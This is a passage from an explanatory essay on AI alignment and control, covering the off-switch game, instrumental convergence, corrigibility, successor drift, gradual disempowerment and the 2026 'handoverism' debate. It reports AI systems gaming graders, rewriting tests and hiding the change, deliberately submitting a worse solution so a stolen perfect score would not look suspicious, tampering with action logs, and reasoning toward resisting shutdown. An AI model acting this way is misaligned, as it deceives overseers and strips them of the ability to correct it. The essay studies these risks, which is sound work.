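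A model's written reasoning doesn't always show when it is acting to please its graders. In tests designed to reveal this behavior, the two o3 models mentioned their graders in their reasoning in 30–32% of cases but acted to please them in 39–42%.

Some researchers doubt that trained systems aim at reward at all. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* covers both Cohen's warning that an advanced system might take control of whatever produces its reward and the reply that reward may not be its main target. On this view, reward only strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. A dog that gets biscuits for sitting may form a habit of sitting rather than a plan to steal biscuits. The o3 experiment suggests that this reply is no longer enough for at least some models, although the same model may act on habit in ordinary chat and think about graders during coding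 tasks.

Nate Soares of MIRI gave a more everyday example in an interview with Persuasion. Users reported that when they told a coding system to fix their program instead of altering the tests that checked it, the system admitted the mistake, then altered the tests again and hid the change. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the system understood the request and still didn't follow it.

### The off-switch game

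Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks engineers make a basic mistake when they give a machine a fixed objective to pursue as if it were certainly right. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine could have a good reason to let people switch it off, since they may know something about their preferences that it hasn't learned.

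*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague, turned this idea into a small mathematical game. A machine considering an act can go ahead at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The machine's payoff is whatever the result is worth to the human, and switching off is worth zero.

Suppose the act is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to her. If the machine acts at once, the average result is

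0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1

If it lets her decide and she never makes a mistake, she allows the good act and stops the bad one:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The machine does better by letting the human decide, so it has no reason to disable the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a machine never does worse by deferring to a human who makes no mistakes than by acting on its own or switching itself off. It does strictly better by deferring whenever it thinks the act could turn out well or badly.

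Now suppose the machine is 95% sure that the act is worth +10, and the human makes the wrong decision one time in five. Acting at once gives 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 8 = 9.1. If the machine defers, she allows a good act 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, which gives

0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 8 = 7.52

The machine now does better by ignoring her. Working out the other combinations shows which change does the damage:

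| Machine's confidence that the act is good | How often the human errs | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | One time in five | 1 | 3.2 |
| 95% | Never | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 95% | One time in five | 9.1 | 7.52 |

An AI's confidence in its own judgment and a person's tendency to err together remove the AI's reason to defer to her, though neither is enough alone. If the AI is 95% confident, deferring is better only if she errs less than about 4% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch. A superintelligence might regard any adult the same way.

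This problem gets worse as Russell's machine learns. The machine studies people to find out what they want, so its confidence should rise over time, which moves it down the table. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of "fully updated deference". Once the machine has learned all it can from people, it gains no new information from their objections.

Overriding the human in the last row is the right thing to do if the machine's 95% estimate is accurate, because it leaves her better off. But if the true odds are even, a machine that acts at once gets 1, when deferring to the same fallible human would have given it 3.2. People most need an off switch when the machine's beliefs about them are wrong, but a machine that is overconfident in those beliefs won't defer. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a programming error in the machine's model of human preferences can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown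 command.

Programmers could make the machine less confident than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the machine less useful, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information in their game. With other sources, the machine might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

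Later work has made the game more general. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves it for any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers the case where the human doesn't know everything the machine knows, as would be normal with a system that reads far more than a person could. In that case, even a machine helping a perfectly rational person may sometimes do better by avoiding shutdown.

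The greatest practical difficulty is that the game assumes a machine that already aims to benefit the human, and developers don't know how to give a neural network that goal. If training instead produced a system that aimed at high scores, its uncertainty about human preferences would give it no reason to defer to people.

### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* argues for the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, a superintelligent system could pursue a stupid or cruel goal. Many people find this hard to believe because they expect such a system to be wise enough to know better.

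Chess programs show on a small scale that a system's skill doesn't determine its goal. A program looks ahead through possible moves and picks those that lead to the highest-scoring positions. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search becomes just as good at losing.

Moral philosophers have a serious objection to the thesis. If there are moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent system should discover them, as it discovers truths of mathematics. But it might know that something is wrong without caring. Some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at least somewhat motivated not to do it. Even if they are right, the system could learn to predict exactly what people call wrong and use that knowledge to avoid getting caught.

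In Shapira's *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, the AI entrepreneur Craig Kaplan and the podcaster Liron Shapira argue over whether more intelligence makes an AI more thoughtful. They also discuss a weaker and a stronger version of the thesis. Bostrom's claim is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Developers train systems on human writing and then reward them for being helpful, so the goals aren't chosen at random, and decent ones could easily be more likely than bizarre ones. The thesis defeats the argument that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it gives no reason to expect bad ones without further evidence about training.

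### Why most goals favour survival

Part of that further argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which argues that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. A system can't finish its task after somebody switches it off or, as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. More money, computing power and electricity would usually help the system succeed, and so would stopping anybody from changing its goal. Bostrom calls this pattern *instrumental convergence*.

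An AI doesn't need to fear death to have a reason to resist being switched off. Omohundro argues that a goal such as fetching coffee is enough, because the AI can't achieve it once it is off. This answers an old objection, noted by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that an AI would have such a reason only if somebody programmed it to want to survive.

Resisting supervision can be a useful subgoal for a system and still not be worth attempting. Suppose a system that accepts supervision finishes its task 90% of the time, while a system that resists finishes only if the resistance succeeds. Resisting is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 90% chance of success. A weak system with a 1% chance should cooperate, even if it cares only about its task. The chance of successful resistance changes as systems improve, even if their goals stay the same, so the good behaviour of weak systems is limited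 evidence of how strong ones will behave.

Omohundro's argument is also weaker for small tasks. A system that only has to fetch one cup of coffee has no reason to keep itself running until next year, and seizing a power station would take far more effort than getting the coffee. thezvi lists several ways a system that seized control of its own scoring might still do no more harm. It might collect its reward and lose interest, or decide the consequences weren't worth the risk. People might also notice while they could still undo the damage.

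These are real possibilities, but companies are trying to build agents that carry out long projects with big budgets, and resources and uninterrupted time are useful for such projects. It also takes only one ambitious system to cause trouble. Kaplan and Shapira debate whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive beside a "Caesar" AI that tries to conquer everything. Kaplan plans to build large networks of AIs that check each other's work faster than people can think. That could restrain a single Caesar if the other AIs are independent of it and try to stop it, but copies of the same system may all have the same flaw.

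### What it would take to define corrigibility

If survival is useful for most goals, developers might try to add an exception for the off switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to define one in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. They wanted a system that would let its programmers correct it or shut it down, wouldn't deceive or manipulate them, would repair its safety measures or at least report when they broke, and would ensure that any system it built had the same properties.

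It is difficult to give a system the right incentives about its off switch. Suppose it gets 10 points for doing its job and nothing for shutting down. It then has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If the programmers offer 12 points for shutting down, it has a reason to get somebody to press the switch, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. If they offer exactly 10, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no incentive to maintain the switch. It wouldn't give up even a hundredth of a point to repair a broken one or to build one into its successor.

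Soares and colleagues didn't find a formula that met all their conditions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the best result as a robot that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

A fair objection is that developers train frontier systems on examples rather than by assigning points for shutting down. A system might therefore learn to accept correction as a general habit, much as people learn manners without a formal definition of politeness. Christiano went further in a 2017 essay, suggesting that a roughly corrigible system would help people find and fix its remaining faults because it would understand that they want this, so a small error would shrink over time.

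This is a hopeful argument, and the failure to find a formula doesn't refute it. It is weakest at the start, because a system that has learned only to *look* corrigible would help people fix the faults they can see and leave the rest in place. Corrigibility would also have to survive in situations very unlike training, such as the first time the system could resist successfully.

### Passing aims on to successors

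Even if one system has the right aims, it may help to build the next, which helps to build the one after that. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of passing its aims on intact. After 50 generations, the chance that they have survived is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

With 99.9% fidelity per generation, overall fidelity after 50 generations is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.95. A failure rate that seems negligible for one system can become a serious risk over a long chain of systems. For the six generations in Häggström's calculation about Anthropic, 99% fidelity per generation would give about 0.94.

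Multiplying the chances assumes that each generation's failure is independent of the others, that the failure rate never changes, and that lost aims never come back. All three are doubtful, and the result is very sensitive to them:

| Assumption | Chance that the aims are intact after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Each generation independently has a 1% chance of failure | 0.61 |
| Each generation independently has a 0.1% chance of failure | 0.95 |
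| 1% chance of failure, but people catch and repair nine failures in ten | 0.95 |
| A single 1% chance that the shared method never works, with no other source of failure | 0.99 |
| The chance starts at 0.1% and rises by a tenth with every generation | 0.30 |

The last two rows support opposite conclusions. Passing the first test is good evidence about all the later ones if every generation uses the same training method and the only doubt is whether that method works. But early successes provide little evidence about later risks if each generation is harder for people to understand than the one before.

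Correction between generations can help even more than the third row suggests. If aims have a 1% chance of going wrong in each generation, but people have a 20% chance of restoring wrong aims in the next, the chance that the aims are right settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%, whether the chain has 50 generations or 5,000. This still leaves about a 5% chance at any moment that a system with the wrong aims is in use, so correction helps only if that system can't do anything irreversible before people correct it.

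It also assumes that people can still make corrections. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems, and that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. In that case, one failure makes the next more likely, while the recovery rate falls towards zero.

Aims might even spread without anyone intending it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model trained to like owls generate lists of numbers. They removed any numbers with obvious associations and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy came to like owls too. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so developers could reduce it by using an unrelated model to produce the training data. But a company that trains each model on the output of closely related models could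 pass on a fault that nobody would spot by inspecting the data.

### Evidence from 2026

In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano gave a simple account of how training goes wrong. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) explains that developers reward results, and a system sometimes finds an easier way to get a good grade than doing what they meant. It compares this to a student who gets hold of the test answers instead of learning the material. Christiano argues that such training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

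In the Hugging Face incident, the agents looked for ways to beat the scoring of their security tests and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

There are smaller signs of the more careful cheating Christiano describes. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic caught this case, and a single case doesn't show how often this happens. But cases where the model succeeded in looking ordinary are the least likely to appear in a report.

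Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) repeats a reason for caution from the news site Gizmodo: some AI safety organisations raise money, and a sense of urgency helps them do it. Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to leave the matter there, and the experiments on o3 don't depend on anyone's motives. OpenAI co-wrote the paper on those experiments, which tested its own model.

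Some of the year's evidence is encouraging. OpenAI's internal tests caught the problem that led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. On 5 November the start-up Goodfire published a training method that uses a *probe*, a tiny model that learns to recognise the pattern of activity inside the main model that goes with a particular concept, such as cheating. Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Adding a penalty whenever the probe detected cheating sharply reduced this tendency, according to Booth.

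This method addresses whether a model reached the right answer in the right way, which ordinary scoring ignores. But Goodfire has tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Training against a detector is also risky, since a model could learn to cheat in ways the detector doesn't recognise. Goodfire expects the internal signals to be clearer in larger models, and researchers can test that fairly soon.

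Another partial fix, *inoculation prompting*, changes the training instructions to permit behaviour that the grader will reward anyway. A model that cheats after being told it may cheat is less likely to learn that breaking rules is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues say this reduces the harm but can still leave the model with bad habits.

Christiano doesn't think any present method is good enough. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he says that RLHF, his best-known contribution, "will probably break down at some point". He puts the chance that his research centre's alternative will succeed closer to 10% than to 50%. In Patel's summary of their interview, better graders and fixes for cheating should help for the next few model generations, but no single approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

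Several methods that are each unlikely to work could together have a good chance of success. Three methods that each had a 40% chance of working would give a 78% chance that at least one did, if their failures were independent and people could tell which one had worked. Neither condition can be safely assumed. All the methods might fail for the same reason, for example because the system had learned to recognise tests. Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, similarly said in his interview with Reed that he thinks the leading companies' combined plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" when models move beyond human intelligence.

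The remaining hope, which Christiano shares, is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves during an intelligence explosion. The best evidence so far is Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers, in which agents did far better than two people at finding ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. If such results carry over to real systems, alignment research could speed up along with everything else, and the usual expectation that safety will fall behind would be too pessimistic.

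However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The experiment was also easier than the real problem because Anthropic already knew the correct answers and could measure how well each proposed method worked. When the strong model knows more than anyone else, nobody will have those answers. People would have to judge the proposed methods by their arguments, or test them on weaker systems and hope that the results carry over. And if the AI researchers had learned to aim for a high score, they would have an incentive to propose whatever looked best to the people judging it.

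## How people could lose the deciding role without any system rebelling

Even if alignment turns out to be easy and every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, people could still lose their say over the future, because what owners ask for depends on what their competitors do. Competition could favour whichever systems are best at spreading, institutions could stop needing people, or people could hand over the big decisions on purpose.

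### Selection without biology

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Darwin's theory to AI. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection operates in any population, with or without genes, where individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions, so the most influential ones will probably be "selfish", meaning that they will behave in ways that spread them at people's expense, whether or not they intend to.

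Agents vary partly because customers give them different instructions. One company might tell its agents never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells them not to get caught. Both sets of agents obey, but the second has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will be tempted to copy the less scrupulous one. Agents probably vary less than their number suggests, since many run on the same few models.

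New models also resemble old ones, sometimes in ways nobody planned. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat encountered a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) recount in *Gradual Disempowerment* how conversations with Sydney spread through social media and the news into the training data of later models. Even models from other companies can behave the same way after a few lines of prompting.

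Some systems clearly spread faster than others, but it is much harder to tell which traits are responsible. Hendrycks lists being useful, merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off and gaining resources. A company is less likely to remove an agent that its daily work depends on than one it can easily do without. But his own example of web browsers suggests that usefulness can matter more than being entrenched. Users left Internet Explorer for browsers that worked better, even though it had Microsoft's monopoly behind it.

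So AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding, which produced animals that serve people. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also very broad. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement of the argument, also applies the term to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less understandable AIs. The power loom would count as selfish by that standard because it put weavers out of work, but this gives no reason to expect a machine that seeks power.

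### Wolves, dogs and AI systems

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply that selection can be more or less Darwinian. In the wild, small random changes accumulate and nobody chooses which ones survive. Engineers can make large changes, predict some of the effects and borrow ideas from unrelated systems. The more closely intelligent designers direct a process, the less reason there is to expect the usual results of blind selection. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders can select for obedience and against aggression.

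Sydney supports them up to a point, because companies now usually modify their products to keep that personality from emerging. The comparison with dogs works less well for intelligence. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses an objection from the scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that breeders select animals for traits like fur colour, which don't affect how easily people can control them, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the ability that lets people control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves, and nobody gives it a budget or access to a company's servers.

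Breeders also have to see the trait they want to remove. Suppose 1% of AI agents have a harmful trait that makes companies copy them 10% more often in each generation (all the numbers are invented). If nobody checks, these agents outnumber the rest after 49 generations. If inspectors delete more than about 9% of the harmful agents in each generation, the trait dies out.

Now suppose that inspectors delete half of the agents whose trait they can see, but one in ten carriers hides it perfectly. The visible carriers soon disappear, leaving only those that inspection can't detect. These outnumber the harmless agents after 73 generations, 24 generations later than carriers would have without inspection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the same point about antibiotics, which promote resistance unless they kill all the bacteria.

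Boudry thinks that AI companies are already selecting against deception, because they retrain models that show it. He also suspects that apparent deception is mostly a model continuing a story in which somebody would deceive. That explains some cases but doesn't fit well with the o3 experiments, which suggested that training had taught a model to aim for high grades. And if penalties sometimes teach models to cheat more carefully, as Christiano says, developers may be selecting for hidden deception.

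Domestication by people would also end if AI took over the breeding. Boudry discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the successful versions produce offspring. He counts this as domestication because people still set the coding tests that largely decide which agents reproduce. If a company automated all its research, AI would choose those tests as well, so the selection would still be intelligent and directed, but no longer by people.

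People would most clearly lose the deciding role if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves across the internet with nobody in charge. In Tierra, a sealed digital world where programs compete for memory and processing time, blind selection has produced parasites and deception. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the same process among superintelligent systems would be a grave danger. Boudry thinks some AI systems probably will go feral one day, but he expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses. He says it would threaten humanity's existence only if a rogue system improved too fast for defenders to respond, but nobody can rule that out.

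### A government that doesn't need its taxpayers

Kulveit and colleagues start from institutions instead of individual AI systems. Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without people's work, taxes and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it. If AI replaces people in all these roles, the dependence ends, even if elections and private property remain.

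A hypothetical country taxes all income at 30%. At first, wages make up 60% of its output, roughly the share in the United States. Then AI takes over most jobs, output triples and wages fall to 5% of output.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,850 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 45 |
| Tax from profits | 120 | 855 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 5% |

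The government is now three times as rich. It could pay out 450 to replace the wages people have lost, and the remaining 450 would exceed its old budget of 300. Everybody might be at least as well off as before.

The government now has less reason to keep them that way. Suppose a school programme costs 10 and raises wages by a tenth. It used to bring in 18 in extra tax, so even a finance minister who cared only about revenue would have funded it. Now it brings in 4.5. A general strike used to stop almost everything, but now it might cost the treasury as little as 5% of its revenue. If AI also runs the police and the army, the government no longer has to worry about officers who refuse to fire on a crowd.

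In this country every AI system has worked as intended, and the finance minister may be decent. But people now depend on the goodwill of governments to eat, and that goodwill has to last through every future election, crisis and coup.

The best real comparison is with *rentier states*, which get their money from sources like oil instead of taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and that people who pay no taxes take less part in politics. They see the opposite pattern in South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education, and which became democracies about two generations later.

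Norway is a counterexample, since it has earned a great deal from oil and remains one of the world's most solid democracies. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they come first. But its government still relies on Norwegians to teach children, staff the ministries and serve in the army, and no country has yet tested what happens when a government doesn't need its people for any of these things.

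### Shares, votes and AI watchdogs

If citizens owned the AI companies, perhaps through pension funds, the profits in the table would belong to them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership could keep people wealthy, but they think people would still lose influence over the economy. Companies that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that waited for human approval, so shareholders would have a strong reason not to interfere. Ownership also depends on a government that continues to enforce property rights.

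Voting power is a stronger objection. Most pensioners don't work, serve in the army or pay much tax on wages, yet in many democracies politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. So governments don't serve only the people whose labour they need. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and even tell them what the existing law was. Pensioners' votes also count because human officials, judges and soldiers would object if a government ignored an election. That makes automated police and armies a bigger worry than the change in tax revenue.

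AI could also help citizens keep watch over the government. Each voter could have an assistant that read every bill and explained whom it would hurt. Amodei has proposed using AI to collect opinions and find common ground, with people still making the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that checking an AI-run bureaucracy may take more AI. That could still work, just as one accountant can check another. But the assistant would have to work for the citizen and be supplied by somebody other than the government.

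Governments, markets and culture sometimes restrain each other, but one can also be used to influence the others. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both politicians and public attitudes. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. In the invented country, redistribution would replace lost wages but make everybody dependent on the state.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled while governments still needed most workers, the process would stop partway. A stall after AI had learned to do most jobs wouldn't stop it, because companies could keep replacing people with the systems they already had.

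Kulveit and colleagues show convincingly that people's influence rests partly on being needed, but not that it would collapse if they weren't. When they wrote, the share of American output going to workers had stayed near 60% for over a century. They propose tracking that share, along with the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. These figures could give some warning, but Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of influence.

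### The quarrel over "handoverism"

In the autumn of 2026, a public quarrel broke out over a more deliberate version of the idea, *handoverism*, the view that people should let AI systems take charge. On 22 October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he calls the "silent consensus" that AI will end human primacy. OpenAI published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, which presents Ball's own views rather than the company's.

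Ball describes a company whose AI systems do almost everything better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a powerful incentive to let the AI systems run it. If this happens throughout the economy, markets may come to serve machines as much as people. Ball thinks people should find this outrageous and insist on remaining in charge, an attitude he calls "human chauvinism".

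The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that Ball's remedies would restrict powerful AI to a few trusted companies, presumably including OpenAI, and that he offers little in the way of an attractive alternative. Ball's employer would benefit from such restrictions, so they deserve careful examination, but that doesn't make his diagnosis wrong.

A month later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei agree that people "will and should" hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* relays the report along with Anthropic's denial. Axios relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't tell how many employees hold this view.

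Amodei answered the same day, 25 November, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that people shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency, even if autocrats decided faster or better, and that the same argument applies to rule by AI. He takes a mixed view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also repeated his warning against letting AI build its successors without human supervision.

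thezvi confirms that this matches Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to an exception he found was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, which Amodei hadn't given. Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Two of them had recently spoken up for it. Sam Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected a "handover" of society.

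It's hard to keep governing separate from doing tasks. Drafting a tax law is a task, but a minister who always signs the AI's draft has let the AI govern. *Types of Handoff to AIs* therefore counts it as handing over decisions when a person is formally in charge but does whatever the AI recommends. People can also hand over *trust* without handing over decisions. A company that approves every step but gives its AI enough access to seize the servers is trusting the AI not to seize them.

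Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, also rejects the silent consensus, according to thezvi. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Aligned systems would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak says the current path won't achieve this. In thezvi's reading, achieving it would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce.

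thezvi dislikes handover as much as they do, but he thinks most companies have no real alternative. Every other plan he knows of is either unstable or at least as bad, except the plan of not building superintelligence. That is a strong claim about plans nobody has tried, although neither Barak's proposal nor Amodei's post refutes it.

### The case for handing over

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon argues that handover is easy to oppose in principle, but in practice organisations that embrace AI keep succeeding. Whatever their original goals, he says, they end up turning over more of the organisation to it. This describes the pressure well and fits Hendrycks's account of competition. It explains why people might hand over control, but doesn't show that they would be glad afterwards.

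Forethought, a research organisation, has published a moral argument for handing over decisions to AI. Its author expects AI systems to make much better decisions than people on a range of important subjects, but worries that they might lock in the moral beliefs of the 21st century. If engineers in 1700 had built powerful machines that permanently enforced the morals of their day, those machines might still be defending slavery. The author therefore argues that people should hand over to reflective AIs, which would revise their moral judgments after thinking them through.

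The history of slavery also counts against handing moral decisions to an AI. People turned against slavery by arguing with each other, without a wiser ruler. A reflective AI might make moral progress faster, but if it reached a terrible conclusion, people might be unable to overrule it. They would also have to recognise a wise AI before appointing one, and a system that had learned to please its graders could sound wise without being wise.

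People could find it difficult to take back control even if the AI allowed it. A reader's comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that institutions could formally stay intact while their staff lost the skill to run them. People who only review an AI's proposals get no practice at producing proposals or carrying them out, and they eventually get worse at reviewing too.

### People who welcome successors

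Some AI researchers think machines should succeed humanity. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described advanced machines as our children. He expected them to outgrow us and inherit the future as ordinary children do, and he welcomed the prospect.

Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that people will inevitably give way to AI or to AI-enhanced humans. He reasoned that no single authority controls what humanity does, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people should try to see that outcome as a success.

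The last step of Sutton's argument is the weakest. The cleverest people don't run most countries, and intelligence brings power only if its owner wants power and others fail to prevent it. The first step also describes only the present, which governments could change by agreeing on limits. The argument makes succession plausible over a long enough period, but "inevitably" is too strong.

The comparison with children is also less comforting than it sounds. Parents usually accept that their children will outlive them, but few would accept being pushed out of their home, and most hope their children will share at least some of their values. Misaligned machines that replaced humanity might have nothing in common with us that we care about.

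### Whether it will happen and whether it should

People in this dispute often answer different questions. Ball and Sutton both think machines could take over the deciding role through ordinary competition, but Ball is appalled by the prospect and Sutton is pleased.

| | Will people lose the deciding role? | Should they give it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Yes, if competition takes its course | No |
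| Barak | Yes, quickly, on the current path | No |
| thezvi | Probably, if anyone builds superintelligence | No |
| Amodei | His post makes no forecast | No |
| Forethought | Not the main point of its argument | Yes, to AIs that revise their moral views |
| Moravec | Yes | Yes |
| Sutton | Yes | Yes |

Predicting that people will give up control to AI doesn't make it right to do so, and they may do it despite good arguments against it, as thezvi's complaint about missing plans shows. The prediction can also influence the outcome. If companies believe their rivals will let AI run everything, each has a reason to do it first, much as developers have a reason to race if they expect others to.

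Hendrycks thinks people who welcome AI successors confuse evolution with progress. Evolution left us with racism and a harmful appetite for sugar, and it could leave AIs in a permanent arms race that would be bad for them too. He also tells those who want to hurry so that AI can spread through the universe that slowing down would, at worst, lose them a few colonised galaxies a year. He considers that negligible compared with the risk of rushing and ruining the whole future.
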